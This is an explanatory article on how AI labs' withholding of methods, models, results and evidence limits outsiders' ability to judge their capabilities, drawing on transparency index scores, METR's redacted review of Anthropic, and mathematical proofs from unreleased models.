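# How withheld research at AI labs limits outside assessment of their capabilities

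## What do outsiders use to judge an AI lab's capabilities?

A handful of companies known as AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Staff at a lab know roughly what its newest system can do because they train it, test it and work with it. Outsiders have to estimate, and how well they can do so depends heavily on what the lab publishes. Several leading labs described their early work openly but later withheld the methods, systems or evidence behind newer work, citing competition, the danger of misuse, or both.

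Each AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose settings a computer has adjusted to fit data. The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. An *internal model* is a model that its developer has trained and may be using but has not released. Outsiders know least about internal models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, particularly those that companies use only internally.

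### Who the outsiders are

Academic researchers study models to learn how they work and where they fail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, says that these researchers, journalists and civil society groups are often the first to identify harm from a technology. Some organizations specialize in testing models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures what models can do and reviews the labs' own risk reports. It accepts no payment for this work, but labs give it access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

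Bommasani and colleagues list three reasons governments need estimates of AI capabilities: officials who buy AI systems have to check what they are buying, officials who write policy have to know whether developers' existing precautions are enough, and regulators have to decide where to send their few enforcement staff. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued in 2025 that if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, biosecurity specialists need to know early enough to prepare.

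Forecasts of AI progress can depend on a single measured rate. Anthropic's published safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI plausibly explains the change. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it probably already had. She works at METR but took no part in its review of Anthropic and had access only to the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

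Rival labs are outsiders too, and they can read anything a lab makes public, which complicates disclosure. For example, Anthropic removed material from METR's report that, in the company's words, "could accelerate other AI developers".

### How labs make a model

Labs train a model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a large body of data, such as text from across the internet. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Post-training* then shapes what the model does, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as creating abilities and post-training as drawing them out, though he grants that the line between them can blur.

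Pretraining and post-training leave outsiders different evidence of a model's capabilities. Pachocki's essay gave OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting each next fragment of text it did not train on. These figures reflect only pretraining, but Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from post-training. Outsiders who can see evidence from only one stage may therefore misjudge the model's overall capabilities.

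### The sources open to outsiders

Research papers can give the fullest account of a method, sometimes enough for another team to repeat the work, but the lab decides whether to write one and how much to include. Public documentation of any kind often has little detail. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they disclose, and their average score for information about training data was 34% (Bommasani et al.).

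Anyone can test a model directly once a lab sells access to it. Testers choose the tasks and publish the results, so the lab has less control over this source than any other, although it still decides when access begins. METR, for example, estimates the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest it had recorded at that point, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The upper end of that estimate was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of test data. For an 80% success rate, the estimate fell to 27 minutes.

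Direct tests can also miss abilities a model has, so they are better evidence that a model can do something than that it cannot. AISI acknowledges that its results may understate what models can do at their best, partly because performance depends on the software around a model, which lets it use tools and work in steps. In late 2024, the average success rate on one set of programming problems was almost 40% higher with the best such software than for the best model with minimal software. A tester with weaker software than the lab's will get a lower score from the same model.

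A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Labs announce scores at launch, and outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models soon learn to ace a new benchmark, which researchers call saturation. Someone then writes a harder test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Scores can also mislead when a model has trained on the test questions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between performance in controlled tests and performance in real use.

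Because results from different tests can't be compared directly, analysts combine many benchmarks into one score, called a *capability index*. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on the AECI had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The measured speed-up depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a document Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR attributed its own higher figure to the unreleased models it could include.

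A *system card* is a developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. It contains results that nobody outside the lab could have produced, such as those from tests before release. The developer picks the tests, runs most of them and writes up the findings. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, complained to Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Developers may also publish the card late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on the model's safety tests, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Published results can also be inconclusive. An independent analyst studied the biological-risk tests that OpenAI had published for o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk.

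Outsiders also estimate a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Training compute indicates the scale of the effort, but estimates of it depend on facts the developer may not disclose.

A few reviewers get *inside access*, meaning access to internal models, data or staff, usually under an agreement about what they may publish. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's review of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. The reviewers reached their own conclusions, but Anthropic could *redact* the report, meaning remove information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

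Outsiders can also use statements by staff, which are quick and sometimes frank. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote after the METR report that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the labs; ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. Staff have direct knowledge, but they also have a commercial interest in how the public sees the company, and their remarks are hard to check. Even candid staff may be poor judges of the company's overall progress. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as normal. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not translate into an equal gain for the company.

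Leaks are the one source that a lab does not mean to supply. *OpenAI reports better margins on business sales amid push for AI dominance* (Bergen, 2025) describes a typical case. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI was keeping 70% of its revenue from paying users after the cost of running the models for them, citing one unnamed person familiar with the figures. OpenAI said it had not released the figures and declined to comment further. Such a leak may be accurate, but readers cannot see the document behind it, and the leaker chose which number to pass on. This leak also concerned OpenAI's finances, which are only indirect evidence of its capabilities.

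### One model from training to release

A lab's staff can score a new model on benchmarks within days of finishing its training, when outsiders can't see the results and may not know that the model exists. Anthropic completed three such models between July and October 2026. In November, METR published their codenames (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) and the months in which training ended, in a report that also mentioned another model that had gone unreleased since 2022. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart of its log-perplexity figures also included an unreleased model, an internal one beyond GPT-6.2.

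In February the lab starts using the imagined model internally to write code and help with experiments. Outsiders may now hear about it from staff or from a reviewer with inside access. The lab may also announce something the model has done without releasing the model. In July 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Outsiders could read about the score but could not test the model themselves.

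In April the lab begins releasing the model to selected customers. People outside the company can now use it on their own tasks, but the lab sets the terms, which may restrict what they can say about it. The public has the announcement, perhaps a system card, and whatever the customers report.

In June, the lab releases the model to the public, and anyone who pays can test it, usually through the lab's online interface. Some developers also publish their model's weights, the numerical settings produced by training, which lets others run and study it on their own machines. Independent testers publish scores over the following weeks. By then the model is about half a year old, and the lab may well be using a better one internally. Developers also keep adjusting their systems after release, so a score from June may no longer apply to the version on sale in September.

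### What a lab can withhold

"Withholding" can refer to different decisions. A lab might sell a model publicly without explaining how it was built, or publish a striking result from a model that outsiders can't use. The table lists four things a lab can withhold, with a recent example of each.

| Kept back | What outsiders are left with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **The method**: how the lab built or improved a system | Scores, and often the system itself | OpenAI attributed the steep improvement in its pretraining in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, without describing the research |
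| **The system**: the model | A reported result that they cannot repeat or extend | OpenAI's olympiad model of July 2025, which Bengio and colleagues still described as unreleased in February 2026 |
| **The result**: a score or finding | Guesswork, or no idea that there is anything to know | OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, which the company kept from the public until November 2026 |
| **The evidence for a claim**: the data behind a conclusion | A conclusion that they must largely take on trust | The material that Anthropic redacted from the public version of METR's report |

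One decision can fall under two rows of the table. McCandlish said Anthropic did not want to share exactly what was driving its speed-up because that was commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. The redacted passages were evidence for METR's conclusions, and some apparently also described methods. Disclosure can also be partial. OpenAI released a result in November that labs normally guard as a trade secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, but did not release the method.

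### Dual-use research

Apart from competition, labs also withhold some research because it is *dual-use*, meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In cybersecurity, a model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help an attacker break in. Bengio and colleagues write that Google's Big Sleep, an AI tool for finding unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. They also warn that criminals could use similar tools to break into systems.

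AISI asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for a procedure with viruses. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Such help saves honest researchers time, but it also reduces the training that a malicious person would need.

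The danger of disclosure depends on what a developer or tester discloses. A score on a biology test helps an attacker very little, but the test's detailed questions and model answers might help a lot. AISI publishes scores but withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so readers cannot check how hard those tasks are.

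## Which labs published early results and then disclosed less?

OpenAI published accounts of its language models GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. It withheld GPT-2 for nine months before releasing it. It did not release GPT-3 or GPT-4 for others to run. It explained in detail how it had built GPT-3, but withheld the method for GPT-4. Google DeepMind and Meta have also become less open, though each still publishes some of its work.

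### OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper. The full model had 1.5 billion *parameters*, or individual weights. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

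OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam. It did not mention competitors. It quoted its charter, written the year before, which predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The company called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Some researchers disagreed with it, and *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient, asked the company to reverse it.

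OpenAI then released GPT-2 in steps. The February version had 124 million parameters, and larger ones followed in May (355 million) and August (774 million) before the full model came out in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI staff monitored public forums and saw people discussing misuse, though this had become less frequent by mid-May. They found no direct evidence of anyone carrying it out, but cautioned that governments and skilled criminal groups are much harder to monitor. Researchers at four institutions, including Cornell University, studied the model under agreements with OpenAI.

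The delay did not stop others from building similar models. A group at Brown University trained and published its own version, and a student in Munich reproduced GPT-2 but decided against publishing. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that motivated people could repeat the results without OpenAI's model, because the company had already described how it worked. Outsiders in 2019 could judge OpenAI's progress fairly well because they knew the size of its best announced language model and roughly what it had trained on, and by November they could run it themselves.

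OpenAI disclosed more about the method with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI trained it and seven smaller models to see how performance changed with size, and the paper listed the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings for each. It also named the five sources of training text and each one's share, from 60% for a filtered crawl of the web to 3% for Wikipedia. The paper reported that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

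With this much detail, readers could estimate the training compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues also plotted the models' prediction error against compute and found that it fell along a smooth, predictable curve.

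OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and offered access through an online service. The GPT-3 paper's account of the model and its training does not explain that choice.

OpenAI began disclosing much less in March 2023, with its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The company left out the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside it), its size, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how it had assembled the data. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", whereas in 2019 it had cited only safety.

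OpenAI still published GPT-4's scores on benchmarks and on exams written for people, along with a system card. It also showed that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller models, but it plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers could see that the prediction had worked but not how much compute OpenAI had used.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
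| **Size** | 1.5 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| **Training data** | Described, but mostly not released | Sources and their shares listed | Withheld |
| **Chips and compute** | Not in the announcement | Type of chip named, compute charted | Withheld |
| **Weights** | Released over nine months | Withheld | Withheld |
| **Reason for withholding** | Misuse | None in the account of the training | Competition and safety |

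GPT-4's exam scores drew the most attention. Fortune (2023) reported a very impressive score on a simulated bar exam and top marks on many Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for college credit. But GPT-4 did poorly on the two English exams, and some machine learning experts suspected that the scores overstated its ability. Outsiders who tested the model could not tell how much of the improvement over GPT-3 came from extra compute and how much from better methods. They would need to know this to predict how capable the next model would be.

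### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google researchers published the *transformer* architecture in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models, as did most other developers for theirs. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report. The scientists described tougher vetting, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and said researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers today.

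DeepMind replied that it still publishes widely, which is consistent with the scientists' account because they were talking mainly about work that competitors could use. A year earlier, in Albergotti (2024), *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Daniel Zhang of Stanford, who helped set up an index of AI companies' transparency, drew the same distinction. He thought large technology companies were still publishing many AI papers but had become less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked. Albergotti found a similar split at Anthropic, which said it would publish all its safety research but held back capabilities findings for competitive reasons.

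A six-month embargo delays a paper without suppressing it, but by the time the paper comes out, it may describe methods that the lab has already replaced. Anthropic, for example, could finish three models in four months.

Three former researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind was particularly reluctant to share papers that made Gemini, Google's main AI model, look worse than its rivals. If they were right, anyone who relies on DeepMind's published comparisons will tend to overrate Gemini. The bias may not entirely favor Google, though. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays another claim from the Financial Times report, that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The researchers spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot tell how many papers DeepMind's rules affected.

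### AlphaFold

The shape a protein folds into largely determines what it does in the body. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the sequence of the protein's chemical building blocks. DeepMind described the system in the journal *Nature* in 2021 and released the code and weights, so scientists could run it on their own computers and check its predictions. Sherwood News reported that more than 2 million researchers in 190 countries had used it. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the work.

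AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins attach to other molecules, including potential drugs. DeepMind published a paper on it in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code. Scientists could use the system through a website that limited daily predictions and barred commercial work. Many objected that they could not properly check or build on the results. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and offered the weights to academics who applied for them.

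Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind and shares its parent company, announced a drug-design system in 2026. It published test results but withheld the system and the details of the method. Drug companies commonly keep their tools private, so Isomorphic's secrecy is less surprising than DeepMind's would have been. Still, academic scientists could run AlphaFold 2 from the start and AlphaFold 3 after six months, whereas they have only the developer's results for the newest system in the line.

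### Meta

Meta stayed open for longer. In February 2024 Albergotti called it the "lone outlier" among the large companies, because it published its research and let almost anyone download its Llama language models.

Meta cut back its documentation before it stopped releasing the weights of its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) noted that Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 in 2023 but none for Llama 4 in 2025. The Llama 2 report listed the kinds of harmful content that Meta trained the model to avoid, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice. Meta published no such list for Llama 4. Outsiders could still download and test Llama 4, but they knew less about what Meta had intended it to do.

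Muse Spark replaced Llama 4 in April 2026, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, but in August 2026 it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, which Hindustan Times covered in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. Researchers can study Muse Glimmer on their own machines but depend on Meta for access to Muse Spark.

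### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

This account includes OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta because they became less open, so their cases cannot show whether AI companies in general did. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers the companies that build the best-known foundation models, is better suited to that question. A *foundation model* is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. A team from Stanford and other universities has published the index three times since 2023.

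The team asks 100 questions about each company's main model and gives one point for each that the company has answered adequately in public. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions were about what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 were about the model and its release, including its abilities and risks, and 36 were about how people use it and how the company polices that use. One question is whether the company has disclosed how much computing power the final training run used.

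Two researchers separately score every answer. In 2025 they agreed 89% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies then see their draft scores and can correct them or disclose more, which raised the 2025 scores by almost 10 points on average.

The index measures disclosure about one released model per company. Research papers on other subjects don't raise a company's score, and a company could score highly while keeping a much more capable model secret.

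### Has disclosure fallen overall?

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The rise and fall don't only reflect changes in how much companies disclosed, because the team also changed how it collected information, which companies it scored and what it asked, and each change affected the averages.

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported top scores of only 47 to 54 in the 2023 edition, for which the researchers searched for public information on 10 companies. In 2024, 14 companies filled in reports at the team's request, and the team published them. The companies assessed in both years disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 questions on average, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's rise in scores to these reports. Some of the 2023 scores may also have been too low because the researchers missed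 public information. In 2025, the team tried an AI agent that found relevant information the human searchers had overlooked on an average of 13 questions per company, although people still had to remove its mistakes.

In 2025 the team approached 23 companies, and only seven submitted reports. The team compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, and those six scored about half as much on average as the seven that wrote their own. Some of the gap arose because only the companies could supply certain information. Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general.

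The questions changed most of all. In 2025 the team kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, adapted 36 from earlier ones and added 55 new ones. Many became harder. A company could once earn a point with a general description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", which the team came to regard as useless. By 2025 the company had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The fall from 58 to 41 therefore reflects both less disclosure and a stricter test, and the averages don't show how much each contributed.

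Comparing the same companies each year removes one source of error. The index has scored five of the largest developers in every edition. The table gives their scores, some of which are calculated from the yearly changes that Wan and colleagues report.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
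| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| **Average of the five** | **38** | **50** | **38** |

As a group, these five companies scored about the same in 2025 as in 2023, but their individual scores diverged. Meta and OpenAI went from the most open of the five to the least open. Amazon and Anthropic improved, and Google's score barely changed. Smaller companies diverged even more. Between 2024 and 2025, IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history, while the French company Mistral fell from 55 to 18.

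The strongest evidence of a decline comes from facts that a company once disclosed and later did not. Wan and colleagues list several:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. It had also described how it caught and punished misuse of GPT-4, and it wrote much less on that subject for its later model o3.
- AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, stopped disclosing the size of its training data, its training compute and its carbon emissions.
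- Meta had reported the number of chips it used for training. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number.
- Mistral's main model in 2024 had open weights, and the one that the team scored in 2025 did not.

These losses vary in importance. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft was publicly known, and Meta's figure of 7.38 million chip-hours is more useful for estimating training compute than the number of chips alone would be. AI21's omissions matter more because outsiders cannot easily reconstruct the missing numbers.

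Several companies disclosed less about their main models in 2025 than in 2024, with sharp drops at Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The evidence for an industry-wide decline since 2023 is much weaker. The five large developers had the same average score in 2023 and 2025. Stricter questions probably lowered their 2025 scores, but four of the five wrote their own reports that year, which probably raised the scores.

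### What companies disclose least

Companies disclose least about how they make their models. In 2025 they earned on average 27% of the points for data, computing power and other inputs, compared with nearly half in each of the other two groups of questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three of the 34 points for inputs.

| Subject | Average share of points, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Size, content and availability of training data | 15% |
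| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and its effects | 29% |
| How the company obtained its training data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules for users | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Capabilities rank fairly high in the table, but readers can do little to check what companies publish about them. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and instructions others would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

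Open weights do not guarantee good documentation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let people download the models that the team scored in 2025, yet the three companies averaged about 30 points. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, kept its weights private and scored 72. Outsiders can test a downloaded model and still not know what data or how much compute went into it.

Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about compute for the models that had used the most of it, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final training runs. IBM, which earned every point for inputs, put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. That model has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020.

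## What does a published result show when the system behind it is withheld?

A lab can publish a model's output without letting anyone else use the model. The most striking examples since 2025 come from mathematics, where people at OpenAI and Anthropic have presented solutions to famous problems, produced by models that outsiders could not try. Mathematicians can check a solution, which makes it better evidence than a benchmark score from the same model. But a correct proof shows only that the model succeeded once, perhaps with help. Outsiders still don't know how often the model fails, what the success cost or how much people contributed.

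### How mathematicians check a proof without the model

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone told the answer is 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, no matter who found the numbers or how. Similarly, a reader who has confirmed that each step of a proof follows from the ones before can accept the conclusion without knowing anything about the author.

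Experts may need months to read a long proof, and they can miss mistakes. Labs therefore often publish a second version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The writer defines every term, states the theorem and spells out the argument in enough detail for a computer to check each step against the rules of logic. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. Cook (2026) pointed out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that this work, called *formalization*, was painfully slow until very recently. Models can now formalize proofs themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra formalized one major proof in 17 hours.

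People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the author claims to have proved. If the author defined a term wrongly, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Results from unreleased models

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high-school students, and its problems have known answers. OpenAI's unreleased model scored 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 problems in a test OpenAI ran itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reported that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean, and that three former medallists graded them independently. Critics complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, training data or costs. Alexander Wei, who led the team, said OpenAI would not release the model or a similar one in the following months, according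 to the same article.

In May 2026 OpenAI moved from contest problems to an open question when another unreleased model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried and failed to disprove it, was impressed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that followed from the disproof. These are stronger confirmation than praise, because mathematicians rarely build on an argument they don't trust.

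In September 2026 OpenAI made a much bigger claim, telling reporters on a press call that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. Nobody outside the company could see the proof at the time of the call. After OpenAI posted a paper and a Lean version, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found the claim narrower.

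The proof describes a whirlpool that tightens and speeds up while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but the proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one. In late November, AFP's *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reported that mathematicians thought the Navier–Stokes proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it. The Clay Institute requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny before it pays the prize.

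OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and published the proof on 8 September, so outsiders learned what the model could do just 11 days after training began. They learned far less from the company's next announcement, on 21 September. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI claimed that the model had resolved more than 100 other open problems but didn't name them, so mathematicians had nothing to check for the next 15 days.

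On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors and promised to correct them. Outside mathematicians had not confirmed the claims when the manuscripts appeared, and the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release did not endorse them. The Lean versions matter a great deal because human referees would need years to read everything.

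On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased research version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the Lean check on his own computer and had seen successful checks by at least three other mathematicians, according to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. AFP still described the proof as unverified. Both accounts can be true if "verified" means that experts have reviewed the argument as well as run the code. Number theorists also had to confirm that the final theorem in the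 code was the Riemann hypothesis, as Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) noted.

Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said in the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that he had not yet understood the proof. He thought it would very probably satisfy him anyway, because a computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does. Mathematicians usually learn why a theorem is true while they check its proof, but in this case they may not understand why until years after they know the theorem is true.

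### The unknown number of attempts

Shortly before August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, including a better limit on how densely spheres can fit together in high dimensions. It supplied a Lean proof of each, along with the model's written account of how it had found the argument. The company called the ten "a selection" and did not say how many problems the model had tried. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that this number was missing and also asked for the prompts, the instructions staff had given the model.

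Suppose a lab publishes ten proofs from a model it has withheld, and these were the only problems the model solved. The model's success rate would be 50% if it tried 20 problems and 1% if it tried 1,000. The proofs would be identical in both cases, so nobody can work out the success rate from them.

The cost depends on the same missing number. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in total at its public prices, or $200 each. Willison took the $2,000 as the price of each solution, which would make the total $20,000. Harvey (2026) made clear in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* that the figure covers only the successful solutions. The table shows how much failures could add if every attempt cost $200.

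| Problems tried | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $2,000 | $200 |
| 20 | 50% | $4,000 | $400 |
| 100 | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $200,000 | $20,000 |

Failed attempts may well cost more than successful ones, because a model that cannot find a proof may continue until its budget runs out. Even so, a 1% success rate would be useful to a lab that could afford thousands of attempts and use Lean to discard the failures. A mathematician with one particular problem to solve would care much more about the difference between 1% and 50%.

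Outsiders could test Astra once OpenAI began releasing it in early September, about a month after the ten results. They still could not find out how many problems OpenAI's staff had tried, and the released version may differ from the internal one.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate because a family can contain several results and some of the proofs may be wrong. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved other problems.

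OpenAI reported in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result in October used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A few results may have used far more than the average. OpenAI also did not follow its standard procedure for some of the most prominent results, including its work on the Riemann zeta function.

OpenAI gave figures for the whole effort that produced its Navier–Stokes proof. It set the model to work on all six Millennium problems that were officially open, along with a few others. Its agents, copies of the model that could run code and exchange messages, produced about 300 billion tokens, of which roughly 130 billion went towards the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six, but the other five are a poor measure of the model's limits because staff moved agents away from them once Navier–Stokes looked more promising.

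### Human help and other people's ideas

A finished proof shows little about who had which idea. Readers know how people steered the Navier–Stokes effort only because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) described it. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), in around 50 hours. Staff gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the effort began.

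By this account, the agents produced the mathematics, but people chose which problem deserved the most effort and which ideas to pass on. Outsiders would have to rerun the model without that help to find out how much it mattered, and they can't while OpenAI withholds the model.

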